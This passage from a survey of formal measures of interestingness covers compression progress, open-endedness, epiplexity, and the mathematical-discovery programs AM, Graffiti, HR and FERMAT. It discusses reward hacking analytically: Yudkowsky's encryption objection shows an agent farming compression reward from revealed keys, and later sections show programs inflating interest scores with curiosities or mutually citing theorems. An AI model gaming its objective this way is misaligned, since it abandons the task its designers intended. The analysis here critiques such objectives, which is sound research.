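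Compression progress is harder to test than learning progress, because nobody can directly measure the length of a person's mental description. *Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks* (Patankar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia as a substitute. It represented the browsing histories of 149 people and the growth of 30 disciplines as networks, with pages as points and hyperlinks as connections. The networks became more compressible as they grew, as the theory predicts. They also became more flexible, and contained more of one kind of gap than randomly rewired versions did, so Patankar and colleagues concluded that curiosity has several drives. However, a reader who clicks links within one topic will also build a compressible network, whatever the motive.

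### The encryption objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection with Schmidhuber at the 2009 summit and later set it out in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He argued that an agent that wants as much compression progress as possible does not need to study the world. It can build a machine that picks a secret key, encrypts very regular data with it, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key.

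Suppose the data are 1,000 zeros and the key is 128 random bits. The encrypted stream looks like coin flips, so the agent has to store all 1,000 bits. It can't guess the key, since trying every possibility at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. When the machine reveals the key, the record grows to 1,128 bits. The agent then decrypts the stream and can replace the whole record with the key and a note that the message was 1,000 zeros. If the note takes 20 bits, the new record is 148 bits long, and the agent has saved 980 bits.

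That is slightly more than it gained by discovering the rule of the alternating bits. The decryption program may take a few thousand bits to describe, but those bits count against the agent's reward only once. It can then ask for a new key every second. After a million rounds it will have collected about 980 million bits of reward, though it will have learned only a million keys.

If the agent were penalised whenever its description got longer, the trick would no longer increase its reward, because each round would bring a net penalty of 148 bits. But almost any new observation makes the description longer, so the agent would usually do best to sit in the dark.

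A better reply uses Schmidhuber's rule that the old and new compressors are tested on the same history. In the first round, the agent learns a general method for unscrambling a stream with a revealed key. The old compressor in the second round already contains that method, so when it is tested on a history that includes the second key, it needs only 148 bits. The new compressor needs the same number, so the reward is zero. The reply works if a "compressor" is a general method for shortening data. If it is a stored description of one particular history, which Schmidhuber's appendix also allows, the agent is rewarded every time.

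*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a way to make the reply more precise. For an observer with a limited amount of computing time $T$, it splits the shortest available description of the data into two parts,

$$\mathrm{MDL}_T = S_T + H_T.$$

The first part, $S_T$, is called epiplexity and measures the structure the observer can detect. The second, $H_T$, measures what still looks random to it. Before the key arrives, the encrypted stream has almost no detectable structure and 1,000 bits of apparent randomness. In the first round the agent adds the decryption method to its structure. In later rounds the structure stays the same, and the entire saving comes from the random part. An agent rewarded only for new structure would therefore get some reward for working out the cipher, which is real learning, but none for the next million keys.

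Human boredom seems to work similarly. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* gives the example of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever. Changing the pixels' colours or the key each time would not make it a different activity.

The reply does not make compression progress a good target for a powerful search. The agent can invent a new cipher each time instead of a new key, or a new kind of puzzle. Each would contain structure that the agent had not met before, so its progress would be genuine by any count of bits. But these puzzles may be dull even though they are learnable. Looks credits a critic named Rayhawk with the broader point that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition do not interest humans. Schmidhuber does allow for external rewards alongside curiosity, and these could draw the agent back to useful work, but only while they are larger than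 the reward from the puzzles.

This objection barely weakens compression progress as a predictor of what people choose, because people rarely have such machines and the evidence from guessing games and browsing histories is unaffected. Whether compression progress fails as a definition depends on whose interest is being defined. If "interesting" means interesting to people, an endless supply of invented ciphers is a counterexample. If it means interesting to the agent, Schmidhuber can accept that the ciphers are interesting to the agent and that we don't share its tastes.

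Yudkowsky was concerned about what such an agent would do to everyone else. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of the paper, he recommends having a powerful AI learn human values in detail rather than giving it any simple goal of this kind.

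## Predicting progress before the effort is spent

A doctoral student has to choose a thesis topic in advance, because they can't write ten theses and keep the one they learned most from. Learning progress and compression progress don't directly help with that choice, since both are known only afterwards.

An explorer could try to learn from experience which objects lead to progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is hard. An object stops being interesting as the learner masters it, so the correct prediction keeps changing. Measuring how much a learner gains from one object may take a whole training run, which yields only one example. And a learner that studies many objects together can't easily tell which of them caused an improvement.

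### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, describe what such an explorer would hope to find. They consider a system that produces a sequence of things $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which might be papers, designs or strategies. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them tries to predict a later one, $X_T$, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ is larger the worse the prediction. The system is novel if

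$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance events. In words, wherever the observer stops and whichever later item we pick, some item after that one will be even harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

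so that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later item easier to predict. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

An endless textbook would qualify if the loss on chapter $T$, after reading $t$ chapters, were $T - t$. A reader who stops after chapter 3 finds chapter 10 harder to predict than chapter 9, but reading chapter 4 would lower the loss on every later chapter by 1.

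Ordinary television static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer knows that every image is equally likely, no future image is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of randomness, the images stay novel, but they aren't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs and an alien expert would find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, stops producing much novelty after about a month of training, so a person watching it would call it open-ended only for that long.

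Interest does not appear in either condition. Hughes and colleagues explain that it enters through the loss, because whoever chooses $\ell$ decides which features of an item are worth predicting. A student following another laboratory's papers would normally try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts, but an observer who cared only about fonts might reach the opposite verdict on the same papers. They require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, which prevents some cheating but wouldn't exclude an observer who cared only about fonts. They sensibly put human observers first, but the formulas do not require it.

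The definition also applies to a whole sequence, including items that don't exist yet. It can't help anyone choose between two unread papers.

### The shortest description at each running time

Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead ask whether past progress on a single object predicts further progress. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ and then stops. If we allow only programs that finish within $r$ steps, the shortest has length $K^r(x)$. As $r$ rises, this length either falls or stays the same.

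The first million digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to write out, while a program that calculates them might take a few thousand. Calculating the digits takes more steps than copying out stored digits. The curve of $K^r(x)$ against $r$ therefore stays near 3.3 million until $r$ allows enough time for the calculation, then drops to about the length of the program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat each such drop as a discovery.

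They include what the observer already knows by attaching the new object $o$ to the observer's compressed record $B$ and studying the curve for the combined string $Bo$. A drop in the curve can then come from a connection between $o$ and $B$. Someone with a long record of the tides might find a table of the Moon's positions dull in itself, but the table would let them describe the tides much more briefly.

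The observer has followed the curve up to some time limit and wants to know whether it will drop again. For the proofs, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure time on a scale where position $i$ stands for $BB(i)$ steps, the most steps that any program of $i$ bits can run before stopping. If the last drop was at position $m$ and the observer has reached position $t$, the stagnation length is $t - m$.

### Why a long pause is a bad sign

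Let $k$ be the length of the shortest description found so far. If the last drop was at position $m$, that description consists of about $m$ bits of structure and $k - m$ bits that look random. Strings with the same curve differ mainly in the random bits, so there are about $2^{k-m}$ of them. For the curve to drop again after $t$, the string must contain at least $t$ bits of structure, which leaves fewer than $k - t$ random bits. Only about $2^{k-t}$ strings fit that description. Dividing the second number by the first gives the main result,

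$$\Pr[\text{another drop}] = 2^{-(t-m)+O(\log n)},$$

where $n$ is the length of the string.

Suppose $k = 100$, $m = 60$ and $t = 80$. About $2^{40}$ strings, or a trillion, have no more drops to come, and about $2^{21}$, or two million, have at least one more. The chance of another drop is therefore roughly 1 in 500,000. This chance halves with each further unit of waiting, so at $t = 70$ it would have been about 1 in 500.

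These figures leave out the logarithmic term. For a string of 1,000 bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 10, so even a modest constant in front of it could change the probability a thousandfold. The formula shows that the chance shrinks exponentially over long pauses, but it doesn't give a usable probability.

If another drop comes, it will probably come soon. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the probability that it comes within the next unit is about half, and within the next three about seven-eighths. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that, other things being equal, the most promising object is the one that yielded a discovery most recently.

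### Three priors

The calculation above treated all strings of the same length as equally likely. This is the Length prior, and it describes a world in which a monkey types the data at random. Under the Algorithmic prior the monkey types a program, and the data are whatever the program prints:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. Strings with short descriptions are more common in such a world, so an observer has more reason to expect hidden structure.

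After a long pause, the Algorithmic prior makes another drop about $k - t - 1$ times likelier than the Length prior does. In the example the remaining gap $k - t$ is 20 bits, so the factor is 19. A drop would also save more, about 10 bits on average compared with 2. Expected progress is therefore larger by a factor of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(k-t-1)(k-t) = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 19 \times 20 = 95.$$

Even after a 95-fold increase, the chance of a drop is only about 1 in 28,000 and the expected saving is only about 0.0004 bits, so an observer in either world should have moved on by then.

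The choice of prior could matter more just after a discovery. With the same 20-bit gap and counts but a pause of only one unit, the chance of another drop is 50 percent under the Length prior and 95 percent under the Algorithmic prior. But for such short pauses, the neglected logarithmic terms could easily outweigh this difference.

The Speed prior also penalises slow programs. On the $BB$ scale, every later program is so much slower that the chance of another drop is practically zero, so an observer who believed in this prior would give up as soon as progress stopped. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the extreme time scale and expect a milder effect at realistic running times.

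### Running every short program

They checked this by running every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, each with a limit of 100,000 steps:

- A 2-Tag system repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a word and adds new ones at the end, according to the first symbol it deleted. They ran about 120 million of these.
- Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbours'. They ran about 34 million starting rows on a ring of 512 cells.
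- Brainfuck is a programming language with only eight instructions. They left out the one for reading input and ran all of the roughly 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

When several programs printed the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could measure how much shorter the shortest available program became as the time limit rose. On all three computers, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew, and it was generally largest under the Algorithmic prior. Results under the Speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

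The experiments count ordinary steps, so they partly answer the worry that the theory applies only to impossible running times. That worry is serious because $BB$ grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In the best-known version, which counts the states of a simple machine instead of bits, the longest run is 107 steps for four states and 47,176,870 for five. For six, the number is too large to write out in ordinary notation. But the experiments are also far from scientific practice, because the outputs of random 11-instruction programs have little in common with a scientist's data.

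The curve also includes the time a program takes to run but not the time it takes to find. If the machine in Yudkowsky's encryption objection encrypted a million zeros, a program containing the cipher and the key would be a few thousand bits long and finish in a moment, so the curve would be near its lowest point almost from the start. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the ideal curve, but no learner could do so here without the key, because it could not find that program.

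Finally, the theory uses only the shape of the curve and ignores what the object is about. A table of random numbers and an unproved conjecture may both have yielded nothing for ten years, but a mathematician would give up on the table sooner. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that accounting for content means choosing a more specific prior, such as one on which mathematical proofs keep yielding discoveries. This is fair, but it moves the judgement of what is promising into the prior, which the theory doesn't supply. They also suspect that some things, such as living organisms and the weather, have structure at so many levels that a long record of discoveries is a better guide than the date of the last one.

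Evidence from neural networks is mixed. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tried to forecast the final error of 1,560 small networks. After 12 passes through the data, of a maximum 240, a model of the training history forecast the final error 30 percent better than assuming the current error would persist. After 48 passes it had no clear advantage. In a separate study of how fast networks would learn a new task, the history did not improve on measurements of the network's current state, but there were only six test histories, too few to detect anything but a large gain.

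### Estimating progress across thousands of goals

Working systems usually assume that a learner will improve at a task about as much as it recently has. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, write this as

$$P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g) \approx P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g),$$

where $P_t(g)$ is an agent's chance of achieving goal $g$ after $t$ rounds of training. With thousands of goals, even the right-hand side is hard to measure, because the agent has tried most of them rarely or never.

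Gaven and colleagues therefore train a language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's chance of success, $C_t(g)$. It learns to give related goals similar estimates, so practice on one goal also updates the estimates for others like it. MAGELLAN keeps older versions of the estimator and calculates

$$|C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|,$$

the change in estimated success over the last $N$ updates. The larger the change, the more often the agent practises the goal, though it always makes some choices at random. The language model is predicting the agent's own success here, not what people would find interesting.

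MAGELLAN was tested in a text-only world called Little-Zoo, where an agent needs water to grow plants, plants to raise herbivores, and herbivores to raise carnivores. Of 25,000 goals, 80 percent were impossible because something necessary was missing, and only about 25 involved raising a carnivore. After 500,000 rounds, the agent using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method did this without experts first sorting the goals into groups. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted failure on every new goal.

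Expert groups still helped the agent learn faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals together, so the agent could easily avoid them. MAGELLAN also helped little when Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals after the agent had stopped progressing on any of them, because every estimate of progress was then zero. The researchers used a small language model and warn against applying the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

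MAGELLAN favours goals with the largest recent change, whereas Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory favours the most recent discovery, whatever its size. Neither paper tests the two rules against each other.

Another option is to spend a little effort as a trial. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a language model on 2,048 mathematics problems and found that problems with similar initial success rates could differ sharply in how much the model improved at them. Training on only the 41 percent they classed as learnable reached the same accuracy as training on all of them, in 3.6 times fewer steps. But they had needed a full training run to find out which problems those were. Their practical method, TrajVal, trains briefly on a small sample and then gives each problem the score

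$$s = (1 - r_{\text{early}}) \times \max(0,\ r_{\text{late}} - r_{\text{early}}),$$

where $r_{\text{early}}$ and $r_{\text{late}}$ are the model's success rates on that problem near the start and end of the trial. A high score means that the model has improved at a problem and still has room to improve. Success rates in the trial ranked the problems much as the full run did, with correlations of 0.94 for the early rates and 0.88 for the late ones.

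### How much structure a learner can absorb

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines epiplexity, the measure of detectable structure that helped to answer the encryption objection, as the length of a program. Among all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within time $T$, let $P^*$ be the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The epiplexity $S_T$ is the length of $P^*$, and the second term, calculated for $P^*$, is the apparent randomness $H_T$.

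Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers train a neural network and plot its prediction error as it learns. The area between this curve and its final level is a rough estimate of epiplexity. The area is zero for coin flips, because the error never falls, and small for a constant stream, because the error falls at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

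The area can also be large because the network learns slowly. If one network needs 500 symbols to find the rule behind a stream and another needs 5,000, the second will have about ten times the area for the same rule. Researchers can correct for this by tuning the network carefully, or by using a stricter estimate that takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute and usually ranks datasets similarly.

The method gives sensible results for three relatives of Rule 110. The network was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under Rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, it soon had nothing left to learn. Under Rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, it learned nothing. Under Rule 54 it kept improving, and the epiplexity was high. Each rule is a table of eight entries, so an observer with unlimited time would find all three about equally simple. With a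 fixed amount of computing, web text had more epiplexity than chess records, and both had more than images. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

The area under the curve is known only when training ends, so by itself epiplexity has the same drawback as learning progress. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) addresses this with EpiSelect, a selection method that fits a curve to the network's error on each source of data, forecasts how much epiplexity more data from that source would add, and uses the forecasts to choose the next batch. EpiSelect outperformed earlier selection methods.

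High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task. For example, an endless supply of invented ciphers could have high epiplexity. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides a test using programs that generate practice data for a language model before it trains on real text. Across programs from different sources, those with higher epiplexity tended to produce models that later predicted Wikipedia text better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Epiplexity was much less reliable for choosing between programs from the same search. In two of three searches, a program from the fifth round had higher epiplexity than the final program, but the final program produced the better model.

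## Scoring rules for mathematical ideas

Measures of novelty, surprise and progress apply to any kind of data, so they don't use what people know about mathematics. Since the 1970s, programmers have also written rules specifically for mathematical ideas, and mathematics has more explicit rules for what is interesting than any other subject.

### AM's rules of thumb

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) described a program that proposed mathematical concepts without a set problem to solve. AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and had no information about numbers or proofs. It used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (later writers count 242 or 243). Some proposed tasks, such as looking for examples of a concept, and attached reasons with numerical ratings to each task. AM combined the reasons into a score, in which the interest of the concept counted most, and always did the highest-scoring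 task next.

AM reached the prime numbers by applying heuristics, starting with sets. It looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic was to loosen any condition that almost nothing satisfies, so AM loosened "equal" to "has the same length", which is close to the idea of a number. Once AM had multiplication, a heuristic about inverting interesting functions led it to divisors. Another heuristic was to pick out the inputs that give extreme outputs. This led AM to numbers with extremely few divisors, which include the primes, and to numbers with unusually many, such as 12 and 60. AM went on to conjecture that every number factorises into primes in only one way, though it found no mathematics on its own that was new to mathematicians.

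Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, examined AM's rules for judging a concept. AM rated a concept higher if it had derived it in more than one way, or if all its examples shared a rare property. It rated a concept lower if repeated searches found few examples. But 33 of the 43 rules for judging concepts based a concept's interest only on the interest of something else. For example, a concept became interesting if it was closely related to a very interesting one.

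A user could start this kind of interest by naming a concept, because AM treated a name as a sign of interest. AM could form only about 170 new concepts in a run, so one name could steer much of the search. If Lenat showed an interest in division, AM was much more likely to reach the primes. Lenat acknowledged that only a "human developer" had brought AM's very best examples to fruition.

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. According to Colton and colleagues, they also questioned how accurately Lenat had described it, and Lenat published a reply. Without an exact account of the rules, a reader can't tell how much of a discovery came from them and how much from an author who already knew about primes. Lenat had suggested collecting heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries, with the primes as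 his example. However, the rules were also useful beyond numbers, since AM was almost as productive in plane geometry when Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from it.

### Graffiti's filters

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti had a narrower aim. It conjectures inequalities about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures is that, for every graph,

$$\text{chromatic number} + \text{radius} \le \text{maximum degree} + \text{number of points with that degree}.$$

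The chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. The radius measures how far the graph extends from its centre, and a point's degree is the number of lines that meet there. For a chain of three points, both sides equal 3.

Graffiti checks inequalities against a store of graphs. It has no formula for interest and instead uses filters to discard dull inequalities. The "beagle" filter rejects an inequality if its two sides are nearly the same concept, as in $x \le x + 1$. The "echo" filter rejects a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also holds for a wider class.

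The "dalmatian" filter keeps a new upper bound only if it improves on every earlier bound for at least one stored graph. Suppose Graffiti has already conjectured that the chromatic number is at most the number of points. It could add that the chromatic number is at most the maximum degree plus one, because for a chain of ten points the old bound is 10 and the new one is 3.

By 2000, mathematicians had written more than 60 papers about Graffiti's conjectures, a far better record than AM's. The filters were only partly responsible for this. Mathematicians had already chosen the quantities that Graffiti compares, and bounds on them are valuable because many are slow to compute. Fajtlowicz also set aside conjectures that were easy to prove. The filters therefore had to remove trivial and repetitive statements about a subject that was already interesting.

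### HR's measures, worked out for the primes

HR, a program by Colton and colleagues, invents concepts as AM did but replaces most of the heuristics with a few numerical measures. It builds new concepts from old ones with ten general rules and scores each concept by adding up the measures, using weights the user chooses. It develops the highest-scoring concepts next.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for five of HR's measures. Let $S$ be the set of concepts so far, and let $X(m)$ record which tested numbers are examples of concept $m$ and which are not, with $e(m)$ examples and $f(m)$ non-examples.

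Suppose that $S$ contains 20 concepts, including "divides", and that the program has tested the numbers from 1 to 20. It can define "is prime" in two steps, by counting each number's divisors and then keeping those with exactly two. It can define "is divisible by 1" in one step. If no other concept has the same examples as either, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | "is prime" | "is divisible by 1" |
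|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | $1/\#\{m' \in S : X(m') = X(m)\}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Parsimony | $1/(\text{entries in each example of } m)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Productivity | $\#\{m' \in S : m' \text{ was built using } m\}/\#S$ | 0 | 0 |
| Applicability | $e(m)/(e(m)+f(m))$ | 8/20 = 0.4 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Comprehensibility | $1/(\text{steps used to build } m)$ | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 |

The parsimony of "is prime" is 1 because each example is a single number, such as 7, while that of "divides" would be ½ because each example is a pair, such as 2 and 4. The novelty formula here follows Colton and colleagues, who made a concept less novel the more often its classification had already appeared. In the version Tsoukalas and colleagues print, novelty instead rises as more concepts share the same examples.

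"Is divisible by 1" is true of every number, so it doesn't distinguish any number from another, yet it scores at least as well as "is prime" on all five measures. The primes' applicability also falls as the program tests more numbers, to 0.25 for the first hundred and 0.168 for the first thousand. HR's own version of parsimony favours concepts with fewer examples, which helps the primes a little because there are only 8 of them up to 20, but "is equal to 2" scores even better on that measure.

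The primes might eventually score well on productivity, reaching 0.15 if three of the 20 concepts came to use them. But their score is zero when the program first forms the concept and has to decide whether to develop it. Colton and colleagues call measures that change as the theory grows "evolving", and point out that a definition's true interest may become clear only much later.

HR also uses conjectures to score concepts. When two concepts have the same examples, HR conjectures that they are equivalent, and rates the conjecture as more surprising the fewer concepts their constructions share. A surprising conjecture raises the scores of the concepts in it. This is a modest version of the mathematician John Conway's test that a good conjecture "should be outrageous".

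Programs can draw opposite conclusions from the same measurement. Colton and colleagues give the example of even prime numbers. One program might rate the concept as dull because it can find only one such number, while another rates it as interesting because it can conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

Despite these weaknesses, HR found 14 integer sequences that Colton and colleagues considered interesting and that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of such sequences. Someone had already defined one of them in 1990, but the others seemed to be new. HR also led to theorems about them, such as that if the divisors of an integer add up to a prime, then the integer has a prime number of divisors. The integer 16, for example, has 5 divisors, which add up to 31.

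### Letting a language model write the formula

In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's ultimate failure to its inability to discover new heuristics. Tsoukalas and colleagues let a language model search for new scoring rules, written as short programs. These programs score the concepts, so the language model does not judge any mathematics itself.

FERMAT, the environment used to test each formula, has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. In number theory, an automatic prover has two seconds to settle each conjecture. At every step, the formula scores all the definitions so far. The system picks several, favouring high scores, and tries some of the things it could build from them. It then scores the results and keeps one, again favouring high scores.

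A formula earns a point whenever the system reaches one of 180 targets. The targets are definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory number theory textbook, and range from basic facts about divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues usually ran a formula for 64 episodes of 60 seconds each and averaged the points.

Their method for improving the formulas is called EvoAbstract. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads some of the best formulas so far and writes new ones. The new formulas run in FERMAT, and the best become examples for later rounds. Every eight rounds, the language model also extracts useful pieces of code from successful formulas and stores them for reuse. An earlier method, FunSearch, evolves programs in the same way but without the stored pieces. Each search lasted 64 rounds, and Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it four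 times from each of three starting points:

- The bare start has only zero, the next-number function and equality.
- The arithmetic start adds addition, multiplication, divisibility and a few other concepts.
- The finite-field start concerns a number system with just 27 elements, and has 67 targets of its own.

| Source of the formula | Bare start | Arithmetic start | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
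| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 formulas | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 formulas | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Comprehensibility, the best of the hand-written measures, gives higher scores to concepts that take few steps to build. GPT-4o, a larger language model, wrote its formulas without feedback, and they often rewarded long constructions with many connections. These formulas led the system to more and more convoluted objects. When the system started from arithmetic, even the best of GPT-4o's 64 attempts scored less than half as much as the evolved formulas, so feedback from FERMAT evidently mattered a great deal.

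The evidence for storing pieces of code is much weaker. From the arithmetic start, EvoAbstract scored 1.6 points higher than FunSearch, but the standard deviation across EvoAbstract's four runs was 10.5. It did worse than FunSearch from the other two starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the stored pieces help early on but later "lock in" known patterns and make the language model's formulas less varied.

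The evolved formulas rely on simple features, such as how a concept was built, how it connects to others and how its examples compare with its non-examples. EvoAbstract's best formula from the bare start gives the most weight to how many ancestors and descendants a concept has. It also includes features such as the concept's age and the variety of rules used to build it. It is surprising that formulas using such features lead to as much of the textbook as they do.

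Human judgement still enters through the list of 180 targets. People already value all of them, so evolution favours formulas that lead to textbook mathematics, and an important concept missing from the list earns no credit. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn a formula for rediscovering familiar mathematics, but gives no evidence about whether the formula would identify good new mathematics. A score of 24 may also represent fewer than 24 separate ideas, because the list deliberately includes several versions of some concepts to credit different routes.

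The formulas failed clearly even in familiar mathematics. They overrated equality, which is useful at first, and the system went on to produce many redundant or empty statements about it. The system reached few of the target conjectures. In the finite field, it defined adding an element to itself three times but did not conjecture that the result is always zero. It sometimes discovered the primes, which many of the more advanced targets depend on, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could rarely do anything useful with the primes.

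### Compressing the rest of mathematics

In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) want a criterion that needs no human labels. They propose that a good library of theorems is short but allows many provable statements to be proved from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it makes the library better by this standard. Unlike Schmidhuber's observer, which compresses its own history, the library compresses everything provable, including statements nobody has written down.

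Some easy tricks don't raise the score under this proposal. Joining 100 theorems with "and" doesn't help, because the resulting theorem is about as long as the 100 separate ones combined. An ugly variant of a known theorem helps only if it is shorter or makes more statements easy to prove.

But the criterion depends on which provable statements count. The rule $x + 0 = x$ proves "7 + 0 = 7" and infinitely many similar statements in one step. If all of them count equally, this rule could outrank almost any deep theorem. Bengio and Whitammer mention a related test of how well a learner that has studied the library can guess whether new statements are provable. They suggest trying it on part of Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That would make the test practical but bring back human judgement, because people chose what to put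 into Mathlib.

They concede that their criterion takes too much computation to calculate directly, and suggest looking instead at how, and how often, later proofs use a theorem. This is similar to HR's productivity measure and, like it, is unavailable when a theorem is new.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied Mathlib in *Compression is all you need* to find out what human mathematics has in common. Their model is decimal notation. Writing 999,999 as a row of strokes takes 999,999 symbols. With abbreviations for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes 54, nine of each abbreviation and nine single strokes. So few abbreviations can shorten the number this much because the order of the strokes doesn't matter. They proved that when order does matter, as in an arbitrary string of letters, even a fairly large set of abbreviations shortens the hardest strings only by a constant factor.

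Mathlib resembles the numbers more than the arbitrary strings. Aksenov and colleagues calculated how long each of about 464,000 Mathlib items would be if every definition and theorem it relies on were written out in basic symbols. This length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions and reached about $10^{104}$ symbols for one result in algebraic geometry. The length of the items as people wrote them hardly changed, with a median of roughly 50 to 120 symbols at most depths. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics occupies the small part of formal mathematics that definitions can compress.

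But dull mathematics can show the same pattern, so being compressible isn't enough to make mathematics interesting, though it may be necessary. Let $A_0$ be the statement "0 = 0", and define each $A_{n+1}$ as "$A_n$ and $A_n$". Every definition is equally short, while the full length doubles with each layer, so $A_{300}$ stands for more than $10^{90}$ copies of "0 = 0".

The same example matters for the two scores that Aksenov and colleagues propose for guiding an AI system:

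$$T_0 = \frac{\text{full length in basic symbols}}{\text{length as written}}, \qquad I_0 = \frac{\text{length of the proof as written}}{\text{length of the statement as written}}.$$

Aksenov and colleagues call $T_0$ "taste" and $I_0$ "interest". $A_{300}$ has a very large $T_0$, and they warn that $T_0$ could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

They also give a counterexample to $I_0$: the theorem that a given logical system has no proof of "0 = 1" shorter than $k$ symbols. The statement can be very short even when $k$ is huge, since "$10^{100}$" takes only a few symbols to write. But the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that, in any sufficiently rich and consistent system, the proof's length must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{k}$, which is $10^{50}$ for $k = 10^{100}$. No choice of definitions can avoid this growth. A program could therefore make $I_0$ arbitrarily large by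 increasing $k$, and mathematicians would regard nearly all of these theorems as curiosities.

Aksenov and colleagues suggest taking account of what a theorem supports, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranked web pages by the links to them. Imagine a reader who moves around the library. With probability $\alpha$ the reader goes from the current item $u$ to something that $u$ uses, and otherwise jumps to an item chosen in proportion to $J_0$, a weighted average of $T_0$ and $I_0$. The share of time spent at item $v$ is then

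$$\pi(v) = \alpha \sum_u \frac{w(u,v)}{W(u)}\,\pi(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{J_0(v)}{Z},$$

where $w(u,v)$ is the number of times $u$ refers to $v$, $W(u)$ is the total number of references in $u$, and $Z$ is the sum of $J_0$ over all items. An item scores well if it is highly compressed or if other high-scoring items depend on it.

This would help with somewhat overrated theorems, but not with extremely overrated ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.85 and a single curiosity has 99 percent of the total $J_0$, it receives more than 14 percent of the reader's time, however useless it is. Capping the scores would prevent that, but it would not stop a program that writes its own theorems from making them refer to one another, as website owners once linked their sites to one another to climb Google's rankings.

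Aksenov and colleagues leave a systematic comparison with human judgements of interestingness to future work. Gangloff objected to single proxies in general, including compression, because nobody had compared any of them with what mathematicians single out.

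## The argument that interest cannot be reduced to a rule

Comparing formulas with what mathematicians pick out as interesting could show which formula does best, but some critics doubt that any formula could do well enough. The most careful argument for this view comes from the philosophy of art, where people asked whether rules could capture taste long before anyone wanted to program those rules into a machine.

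### Sibley's vase

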